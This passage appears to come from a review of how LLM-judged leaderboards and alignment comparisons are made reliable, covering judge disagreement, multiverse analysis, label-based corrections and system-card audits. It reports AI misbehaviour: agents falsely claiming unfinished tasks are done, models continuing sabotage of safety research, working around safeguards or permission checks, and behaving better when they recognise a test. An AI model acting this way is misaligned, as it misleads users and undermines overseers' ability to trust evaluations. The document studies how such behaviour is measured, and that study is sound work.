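| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |

The judge counts assume 30 questions and three runs. The ceiling exists whichever judges take part, but its level depends heavily on which judges count as acceptable. A reliability figure means little unless its publisher names the judges it covers. The judges should also come from different companies. In a separate panel of open models, judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family.

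Changing the protocol helped as much as adding many judges. Anand's main experiment used a generic rubric. With MT-Bench's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling on matched material rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

When judges chose between two responses instead of scoring one, the ceiling rose to 0.986. This seems to conflict with the pairwise experiments by Ayyagari and by Han and Kim, where changing the judge reversed many pairs of models. Most of the difference probably arises because the systems Anand compared varied so widely in quality. Their win rates had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, compared with about 3.3 for the model-by-judge interaction. If the win rates had a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same interaction would give a ceiling of about 0.59. Pairwise judging may well be better than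 scoring, but results from 11 such different systems can't show that one judge is enough to rank close competitors.

Anand also found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so always showing the candidates first might affect some more than others. But with about 20 questions per system, some of that variation must be chance.

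Stored answers may have affected some of Ayyagari's reruns. They also affected Anand's repeats, 99.8 per cent of which were identical at first.

### Ranking under every defensible protocol

Variance components give one figure for a whole leaderboard. A reader who wants to know whether model B really beats model C needs results for that pair. One way to get them is multiverse analysis, which Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Psychologists often have several reasonable ways to prepare the same data, and the proposal was to run the analysis on all of them and report every result. For a leaderboard, the steps are:

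1. State what the ranking should measure.
2. List the choices in the scoring protocol and the defensible options for each, and remove combinations that don't make sense together.
3. Publish the list before scoring anything.
4. Score the same stored outputs under every remaining protocol and rank the models each time.
5. For every pair of models, report the share of protocols that keep their order, and which choices reverse it.

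Suppose three judges, two rubrics and two rules for ties give 12 protocols.

| Order on the published leaderboard | Protocols that keep it | Protocols that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | 12 of 12 | None |
| B above C | 8 of 12 | All four that use Judge 3 |
| C above D | 7 of 12 | Five with no clear pattern |

The last two shares are similar but have different explanations. C and D are probably close to tied. B and C differ in some way that Judge 3 scores differently from the other judges, and the next step would be to read the outputs to identify it.

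In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge GPT-4.1 mini against o3-mini on 500 Arena-Hard prompts under eight sets of instructions. The sets combined three choices: general criteria or accuracy first, reasoning before the verdict or the verdict alone, and with or without a description of the task as coding help. On a scale where 50 is a tie, GPT-4.1 mini led under all four sets with reasoning, scoring 53.0 to 53.9, and trailed under all four without it, scoring 49.4 to 49.9.

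Scores so close to 50 hardly show that o3-mini is better, so "ahead in four and level in four" would be a fairer summary. The instructions without reasoning also left out steps such as writing a reference answer, so a critic could reasonably reject them as inferior.

A multiverse analysis also needs repeat runs of the same setup, to show how much the results vary when nothing is changed. Three identical runs of the default setup placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models. Putting accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9 per cent of prompts, but rerunning the default setup changed it on 21.2 per cent. Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative setups in advance and running each twice.

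### Who decides what is defensible?

Whoever draws up the list of protocols can still steer the result. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, describe three ways to make the list: reviewing the literature, asking a panel of experts, or asking many independent teams for the one method each would choose. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) argues for the third because a single team can selectively add or omit options.

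Common use isn't enough to qualify a judge. Selecting judges through a literature review of safety scoring would include OpenAI Moderation, which flagged many refusals as harmful in the experiment by Wan and colleagues. Short and colleagues also suggest checking that each protocol meets a minimum standard of quality. For a judge, that could mean a minimum level of agreement with a small set of human labels.

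Two protocols can both be defensible without being interchangeable. Short and colleagues give the example of two scores for a memory or perception task: the share of correct responses, and a measure that removes a person's bias towards answering yes. Psychologists use both, but the scores measure different things. So do a safety rubric that penalises any answer to a harmful request and one that penalises only usable detail. If two models swap places between those rubrics, the reversal is evidence of fragility only if the leaderboard's "safety" could equally have meant what either rubric measures.

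Agreeing on which analyses to include can be as hard as agreeing on the answer. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, describes two teams that ran multiverse analyses, which repeat an analysis under different choices, on the same data about teenagers and digital technology. One team concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other disputed some of the first team's choices and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being. In another case, a critic first fixed the exact question and found that much of the variation came from analyses that did not make sense for that question.

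The share of protocols that keep an order also doesn't measure the probability that the order is right. In the imaginary example, B beats C in 8 of 12 protocols. Adding four slightly reworded rubrics for Judge 3, each with both rules for ties, could turn that into 8 of 20 without any new evidence. Rohrer and colleagues consider the method a valuable reminder that an analysis could have gone differently, but warn against taking it too seriously as a way to settle a question. For a leaderboard, a list of the choices that reverse a pair's order is more useful than the percentage of protocols that keep it.

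### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Comparing several judges shows that they disagree but not which of them is right. A judge can even reverse the order of good models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions when the judge's own answers serve as the answer key and the models correctly answer every question the judge gets right. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, model A is right on those 80 and 10 more, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 more. B's true score is 95 and A's is 90. But the judge marks B wrong on the 15 extra questions and A wrong on the 10, so it gives A 90 and B 85.

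Prediction-powered inference corrects such errors with a small set of trusted labels. The judge scores a large number of a model's outputs, and people label a random sample of them. Then

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

| | Judge's pass rate on 10,000 outputs | Judge's pass rate on 200 labelled outputs | Human pass rate on the same 200 | Corrected pass rate |
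|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 71% | 62% | 61% |
| Model B | 66% | 64% | 65% | 67% |

In this invented example, the judge scores A nine points too high and B one point too low, and correcting for this reverses their order. The new order is also uncertain. If the judge and the humans disagree on 15 per cent of each model's outputs, B's six-point lead has a standard error of about 3.9, assuming the two samples are independent. The 400 human labels alone would give a lead of three points with a standard error of 4.8.

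The method assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of all outputs. It also needs labels for every model in the ranking, because a correction based on one model and applied to all would shift every score equally. That would remove the judge's overall severity but leave the ranking unchanged. At 200 labels per model, a leaderboard of 20 models needs 4,000 labels.

### Why the judge saves at most half the labels

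How many human labels the judge can replace depends on ρ, the correlation between its labels and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make n human labels do the work of more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

however many outputs the judge scores. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the model succeeds at its task (and at least half the time). In that case the judge at most doubles the value of each human label, so it saves at most half of them.

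For example, a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge marks 100 of the 1,000 incorrectly. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, and its only mistakes are marking 100 right answers wrong. Half of the 200 answers it marks wrong are then actually wrong. The remaining variance per answer is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, so each human label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels used without it.

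This limit is severe for safety rankings. If a model gives safe responses 97 per cent of the time, the proof applies even to a judge that agrees with the human labels on 96 per cent of the model's responses.

Preference votes are different, because an average model wins only half its comparisons and most judges agree with people more often than that. The general formula still applies. If a judge agrees with people 85 per cent of the time on evenly split comparisons, its ρ is 0.7, and using it makes each human label worth just under two. The best of Han and Kim's judges had a kappa of 0.30 with single human votes. If its ρ was about the same, it would make each human vote worth only about 1.1.

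In experiments on the general-knowledge test MMLU, the value of a label stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. The limit is higher for tasks that are easier to grade than to do. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to four.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

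Another approach models the judge's mistakes directly. Suppose a judge flags a share t of truly harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones. If a model's true rate of harmful responses is θ, the judge's flag rate is f + (t − f)θ, and so

θ = (flag rate − f) / (t − f)

Zhou and colleagues used this arithmetic to estimate the share of wrong answers in BIRD. The result is very sensitive to f when harm is rare. With a flag rate of 20 per cent and t = 0.9, the true rate is 12.5 per cent if f is 0.10 but 6.7 per cent if f is 0.15.

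A small labelled sample leaves t and f uncertain, so their estimates may be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts both to ranges based on the labelled sample. If people find ten harmful responses and the judge catches eight of them, the method limits t to between about 0.60 and 0.88, the 75 per cent interval for t. It then picks the values of θ, t and f that best fit all the labels within these ranges.

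The ranges will sometimes exclude the true value, which biases the method's estimates. But these estimates have less random error than those from prediction-powered inference, which are right on average. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9 per cent lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30 per cent lower when it treated outputs separately according to the judge's confidence. These correspond to reductions of up to about 5 and 16 per cent in the typical size of an error. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

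Shen and colleagues estimate one model's failure rate, not a ranking. Measuring t and f once and using them for every model saves money, but it assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes about all of them, so it can't correct a ranking that changed because the judge's mistakes differ between models.

### Estimating reliability without human labels

Sometimes there are no human labels at all. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry formula with a number γ for each judge:

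P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here s is a model's quality, and γ is how sharply the judge responds to differences in quality. If two models are 0.5 apart, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the better one 73 per cent of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.2 does so 52 per cent of the time. The fit estimates every s and γ together and gives more weight to judges with a higher γ. On several public benchmarks, its rankings matched human preferences better than those from a fit that weighted all judges equally.

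This model gives all the judges the same underlying order, so it cannot represent a judge that favours a company or a style. If most of the judges prefer long answers, the fit treats length as quality and rates a judge that ignores length as unreliable. Xu, Tan and colleagues warn that γ measures agreement with the ranking the fit has learned, not correctness. In Han and Kim's study, GPT-6 Luna clearly preferred the voters' choice in some pairs of models and clearly opposed it in others, and the formula cannot represent a judge like that either.

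If the formula were true and every judge compared every pair equally often, counting wins would eventually give the right order, since each judge would favour the better model at least slightly. The weighting would still reduce noise and produce more accurate confidence intervals.

Another approach is to add a term for a known bias, such as a preference for elaborate answers, to the formula and subtract its effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate this bias from quality when each item has a fixed style. Suppose a judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 57 per cent of the time. The elaborate answer may be better by 0.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale, or it may be worse by 0.2 and the judge adds 0.5 for elaboration. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, even with more comparisons or other answers. The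 analyst has to choose between them by making a prior assumption, usually that style is unrelated to quality.

When that assumption holds, the correction can help a lot. On answers built from true and false statements, with elaboration added independently of quality, Llama 3.1 8B found 50% of the true top five without the correction and 82% with it. For a simulated unbiased judge, the correction lowered the share from 86% to 79%. It also made results worse on datasets where better answers tended to be longer.

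Analysts can test the correction on ten or more trusted labels and apply it only if it improves agreement. Or they can write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from style. Arena's style correction is a partial solution because the same model writes answers of many lengths, so the fit can estimate how its results vary with length, but it still can't separate length from completeness.

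### When can judges recover the true order on their own?

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, work out what is possible with unlimited outputs and no human labels. For pass-or-fail scores, even a weak judge recovers the right order under two conditions. It must make each kind of mistake equally often for every model, and it must pass good outputs more often than bad ones. The flag-rate formula above shows why: if t and f are the same for all models and t is larger than f, a model with more harmful responses always gets more flags. (The judge in the yes-or-no example broke the second condition, since it approved every wrong answer and rejected some right ones.)

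With three or more score levels, these conditions are no longer enough. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each model as 1, 2 or 3.

| | Answers scored 1, 2 and 3 | Average | True scores if the judge marks one in six true 2s as a 1 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25, 50, 25 | 2.00 | 15, 60, 25 | 2.10 |
| Model B | 40, 15, 45 | 2.05 | 37, 18, 45 | 2.08 |

If the judge is always right, model B is better than model A. If the judge is slightly harsh on middling answers, A is better, because it has more of them. The judge treats both models alike in either case, and more scoring by the same judge would not show which case is true. Models whose scores differ greatly can still have a clear order, because that order would be wrong only if the judge made implausible errors.

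Turning the scale into pass or fail doesn't necessarily solve this. A judge usually makes more mistakes on borderline outputs, so its error rate will differ between a model with many such outputs and a model with few.

Vossler and colleagues suggest expressing the range of plausible judge errors as a Bayesian prior, calculating the ranking, and repeating this with other priors. They also let the error rates vary between models. Their rank intervals contained the true rank more often than those of existing methods, by 30 per cent in some cases. If two models keep the same order under every plausible prior, human labels aren't needed to settle that order, so the labelling budget can go to pairs whose order changes.

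### Whose labels does the correction use?

Every correction based on human labels moves the scores towards the labelers' opinions, including their mistakes. In Jha's data, the gap between two models could differ by up to 4.9 percentage points depending on whether experts or crowdworkers supplied the trusted labels. With enough labels from either group, prediction-powered inference would accurately reproduce that group's ranking, but its error bars would not reflect the disagreement between the groups.

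Methods without human labels have a similar dependence, because they rely on what the judges share or on what the analyst assumes. If it is disputed who should provide the labels, a benchmark's developers can have two candidate pools of people label the same sample, then run the correction once with each pool's labels. If two models swap places between the two corrected rankings, more labels from either pool won't settle their order, and someone has to decide whose judgment the ranking should represent.

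## What would it take to show that one model is better aligned than another?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it described the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to the news site Transformer. Nobody could test that claim as worded. "Aligned" roughly means that a model does what its developers and users intend without harming others, and a model can do this well in one way and badly in another, for example by refusing to help with fraud but flattering its users.

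Khan and Hadfield-Menell draw on a framework by Wallach and colleagues (2025) that distinguishes a broad idea, a precise definition of it, the instrument that measures it and the resulting score. People who call a model "more aligned" often draw a conclusion about the broad idea directly from the score.

### Making the claim specific

"Model A is better aligned than model B" becomes testable once someone specifies five details. The table specifies them for two imaginary coding agents.

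| Detail | Choice in this example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Telling the user that a task is finished when it isn't | Models can rank differently on different behaviours |
| Prompts | 2,000 coding tasks that no agent can finish, for example because a file is missing | An agent that finishes a task has no failure to hide |
| Standard | The judgment of software engineers and of the managers who commission their work | The two groups may disagree about what is misleading |
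| Margin | Three percentage points | With enough data, even a trivial gap is statistically significant |
| Scoring protocols | Three judges, each with two rubrics | A lead under one judge may come from that judge's preferences |

The claim is now that A's rate of false completion claims on such tasks is more than three points lower than B's, by both groups' standards and under all six protocols.

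Developers also need to state exactly what they tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable has extra safeguards that pass some requests to older models. With these safeguards on, Fable scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

### What evidence to collect

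The developers should publish the whole protocol before they score anything. Otherwise they can try several versions and report the most flattering one. If A and B are equally good and the six protocols give independent results, at least one will put A significantly ahead about one time in seven.

The judges should come from several companies, because related judges tend to share preferences. People should also label a sample of each model's outputs, since even unrelated judges can make the same mistakes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite one study in which safety judges overestimated the success of attacks by a factor of three to four, depending on the model under attack. In another, an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent, a bias that would help models that often apologise.

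The developers should keep every annotator's label and group, as well as the majority verdict. If two engineers and one manager label each output, the engineers decide the verdict whenever they agree. Someone who has only the majority verdicts can't tell whether the managers were careless or had a different standard.

Both the models and the judges need repeated runs, because their outputs vary by chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends running each judge at least five times, publishing how often its verdicts change, and using more than one judge.

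The results should include the share of protocols that rank model A above model B, as in a multiverse analysis, and a list of those that don't. If the evidence doesn't settle the order, the two models belong in the same tier.

### A worked example

Suppose each agent attempts every task five times, producing 20,000 reports to users. The three judges mark every report under both rubrics, with five runs each. The narrow rubric counts only explicit false claims, such as "all tests pass" when some failed. The broad rubric also counts reports that leave out a failure the user would want to know about.

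Engineers and managers then each label one report per agent for 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. The developers use each group's labels to correct Judge 1's scores by prediction-powered inference, described in the previous section.

The table shows B's rate minus A's, in percentage points, so a positive number favours A. All the numbers are invented. The 95 per cent intervals are ±1.6 points for the judges and ±2.5 for the corrected results.

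| Source of the verdicts | Narrow rubric | Broad rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | +6.0 | +3.5 |
| Judge 2 | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| Judge 3 | +5.0 | −1.5 |
| Judge 1, corrected with engineers' labels | +5.8 | +2.0 |
| Judge 1, corrected with managers' labels | +6.2 | −2.0 |

Under the narrow rubric, all five intervals lie entirely above the three-point margin. The developers don't need to correct for making five comparisons, because the claim requires A to pass all of them. If A's true lead were three points or less in at least one comparison, A would pass that one by luck at most about one time in 40, and so would pass all five no more often than that.

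Under the broad rubric, no interval lies above the margin. The engineers' labels favour A and the managers' labels favour B, but both intervals include zero. A's lead in five of the six combinations of judge and rubric is less convincing than it sounds, because the exception and all the doubtful cases come from counting omissions.

The original claim therefore fails, but the evidence supports a narrower one: "On coding tasks that can't be finished, A makes explicit false claims of completion less often than B, by more than three percentage points, under all three judges and by both groups' standards. If misleading omissions also count, the order of the two models is unsettled."

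That still doesn't show that A is better aligned in general. To support that claim, the developers would have to list other behaviours in advance and show that A isn't meaningfully worse on any of them. If A is better on some and worse on others, the overall order depends on how much each behaviour matters, and the developers should publish the weights they chose.

### When groups prefer different models

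Suppose more labels show that the two groups really do disagree. Engineers prefer A's reports 60 per cent of the time, and managers prefer them 45 per cent of the time. If engineers make up a share s of the people counted, A's overall win rate is

45 + 15s per cent

and A comes first if engineers are more than a third of the total. No further testing of the models can determine what s should be. HUMAINE weights its groups by census shares, while Arena in effect weights people by how often they vote. Both produce an average, and both involve a choice about whom to count.

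One way to avoid choosing weights is to rank model A above model B only if A does better in every group. A then leads whatever the groups' weights. This gives a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. If engineers rank three models A, B, C and managers rank them B, A, C, then A and B both rank above C, but neither ranks above the other. Leaving A and B unranked doesn't mean they are equally good, since each group may strongly prefer a different one.

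This rule gives every group a veto, and small groups produce noisy results. Suppose A really is better in each of 22 separate groups, and each group's data have a 90 per cent chance of showing it. The chance that all 22 do is only about 10 per cent. A more practical rule would let A trail in some groups by a small margin set in advance. Someone also has to decide which groups get a veto. Fraudsters would prefer the model that helps with fraud, and few people would want that preference to block a safety ranking.

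### Cycles and maximal lotteries

Sometimes even a single group's votes don't produce an order. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, give an example with three models and two language groups. In terms of win rates, it looks like this:

| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 80% | A wins 80% |
| B against C | B wins 80% | B wins 80% |
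| A against C | A wins 80% | C wins 80% |

Among English speakers, model A beats B and C. Among Spanish speakers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit to the Spanish votes would give all three models the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

Because of the cycle, the rule that every group must agree also fails to produce a partial order. Both groups rank A above B and B above C, so a partial order would have to rank A above C, but the groups disagree about A and C. The rule is guaranteed to produce a partial order only if each group's own preferences are free of cycles.

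A maximal lottery, which Kreweras first proposed and Fishburn later studied, handles cycles by giving each model a probability instead of a rank. Let mᵢⱼ be the share of comparisons that model i wins against model j minus the share it loses. The probabilities p must satisfy

p₁m₁ⱼ + p₂m₂ⱼ + … ≥ 0 for every model j

so a model drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. For the English speakers, A gets a probability of 1. For the Spanish speakers, each model gets one-third. Nobody has to choose a model by chance, because the models with a probability above zero can simply serve as a top tier. Adding an exact copy of a model only splits that model's probability, whereas it can change a Bradley–Terry ranking.

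Pooling the groups still involves an unstated choice of weights. If English speakers count for 51 per cent, A gets all the probability, but if they count for 49 per cent, A and C get about 49.5 per cent each and B gets 1 per cent.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which make the worst result in any group as good as possible. Here, the robust lottery picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. In both groups, it wins at least 40 per cent of the time against any model, while A alone would win only 20 per cent of the time against C among Spanish speakers.

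Khalaf and colleagues applied an ordinary lottery and a robust lottery to Arena votes from four language groups. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. A mix like this is useful to a company that can offer several models, but it doesn't show which model is better aligned, because the votes record which answers people liked and an analyst still has to choose the groups.

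### How companies compare their models

Developers publish system cards, which are technical reports on how they tested a new model. Anthropic's 2026 cards include an automated audit similar to Petri, the public tool described earlier.

In April, Anthropic checked how much the results for Claude Mythos Preview depended on the models running the audit. It ran the audit once with Claude Opus 4.6 as auditor and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. None of the several dozen measures showed Mythos Preview significantly worse than an older model in one version and significantly better in the other. This is good evidence against large reversals, but both judges were Anthropic models, and the check would not have caught a lead that appeared in only one version.

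The same card compares Mythos Preview with other companies' models using Petri itself. Three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored 362 investigations per model. An early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures. The published chart averages the three judges' scores, so it doesn't show whether the judges ranked the models in the same order. Publishing each judge's scores separately would require no extra testing.

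Outside testers got less favourable results from early versions of Mythos Preview. In one test, they had the model continue work in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases and a later version did so in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The final version improved on earlier models on nearly all of Anthropic's own safety measures, so the ranking seems to depend on the behaviour tested, though the comparison is imperfect because the two sets of results come from different versions.

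By September the audit had grown to about 4,100 sessions per model, and Anthropic published 95 per cent intervals with the scores. Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5. It accepted unverifiable claims of permission more readily than Opus 5 but ignored explicit instructions less often. A partial order that required a better score on every behaviour would therefore rank neither Mythos 5.1 nor Opus 5 above the other.

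Even on honesty alone, models don't have a single ranking. Mythos 5.1 seemed somewhat more honest than earlier models in the audit, but it was more willing than recent ones to assert something false when instructed to in a system prompt.

Mythos 5 was both the judge in this audit and one of the models compared. If it favoured its own behaviour, Mythos 5.1's lead over it is probably real. If it also favoured close relatives, the small measured gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 could be smaller than the true gap. The intervals don't account for either bias.

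Anthropic's summary claims are fairly careful. In June, it described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, which is much like placing them in the same tier. In July, it called Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", at least specifying the test.

OpenAI's claim about Astra is much broader than a comparison among its own models can support. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. This comparison is specific and useful, but it includes no other company's models.

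After publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI updated some of the alignment evaluations and removed a chart comparing metrics, to reduce confusion. The public change log helps, but anyone comparing Astra with a later model still needs to check that both scores come from the same version of the test.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on their transparency and verifiability, not on how the models behave. Readers also can't safely rank the companies' models from the scores in their cards. Anthropic warns that its audit's absolute scores partly reflect the choice of scenarios, so they are useful mainly for comparing models given the same audit.

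A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this awareness appeared to influence a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

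The effect on a comparison could be large. Suppose two models misbehave in 10 per cent of the sessions in which they don't recognise a test, and never in the others. If the first recognises a test in 43 per cent of sessions and the second in 32 per cent, their measured rates of misbehaviour would be 5.7 and 6.8 per cent. The first would look safer, even though both behave the same way when they don't recognise a test. Adding judges wouldn't fix this, because they would be scoring the same misleading behaviour.

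### Is this too much to ask?

Perhaps few companies will do all this for every model, but the automated part is often cheap. *Pinned and Still Unstable* argues that its recommendations would add little to the cost of training the models, though judging long agent sessions would cost more than judging single answers.

Collecting human labels takes the most effort. The worked example needs 4,000 of them, which would take about 333 hours at five minutes each. A leaderboard of 20 models would need 40,000 labels and ten times as many hours. It makes more sense to save this effort for the few comparisons on which a decision depends, such as whether a new model is at least as safe as the one it will replace.

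Such strict rules would leave many close pairs of models unranked, but some of the order would survive, and a decision often needs only a coarse order. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the ranks of the six most stable models had standard deviations of at most 0.78 across 20 combinations of prompts and scorers. A buyer could have confidently avoided two of the models whose refusals had been removed, even without knowing the order in the middle. If the best candidates are too close to rank, the buyer can choose between them on price or speed.

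A coarse order is less helpful when the worst behaviour is very rare. In Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safeguards or turned off permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. Suppose model B does something dangerous in one session in 10,000 and model A never does. If the audit's scenarios don't make that behaviour more likely, an audit of 4,100 sessions would contain no case from either model about two-thirds of the time. Telling the models apart would take far more sessions, or scenarios designed to provoke that behaviour.
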